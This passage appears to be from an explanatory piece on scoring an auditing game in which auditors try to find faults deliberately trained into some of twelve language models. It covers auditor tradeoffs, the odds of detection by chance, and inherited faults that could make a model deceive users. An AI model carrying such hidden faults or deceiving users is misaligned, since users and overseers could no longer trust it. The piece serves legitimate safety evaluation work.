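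|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious auditor | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Thorough auditor | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Auditor that accuses every model | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The cautious and thorough auditors tie, but they would suit different users. A company about to release a powerful system might prefer the thorough auditor, because investigating two false alarms is easier than repairing the damage from a missed fault. Someone screening hundreds of low-risk models might choose the cautious one. The organisers should therefore publish the finds and false alarms separately, as well as the total.

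Twelve models are enough to identify a very good or a very bad auditor, but not to rank similar ones. An auditor that wrongly accuses half of all sound models would still clear all four sound models in the test about one time in 16. Accusations would be weak evidence without descriptions of the faults. If an auditor knew that eight models were faulty and picked eight at random, it would include at least seven of the faulty ones about 7% of the time. It is far less likely to describe seven faults correctly by luck, so the descriptions provide most of the evidence.

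The organisers also need a rule for faults that the original model had before anyone trained it further. Such a fault could make a supposedly sound model deceive users in some situation, and counting a participant's discovery of it as a false alarm would punish good work. Assessors could try to reproduce the behaviour in new conversations and, if they succeed, cancel the penalty and list the discovery separately. They should then check the other eleven models for the same fault, since all twelve came from the same original.
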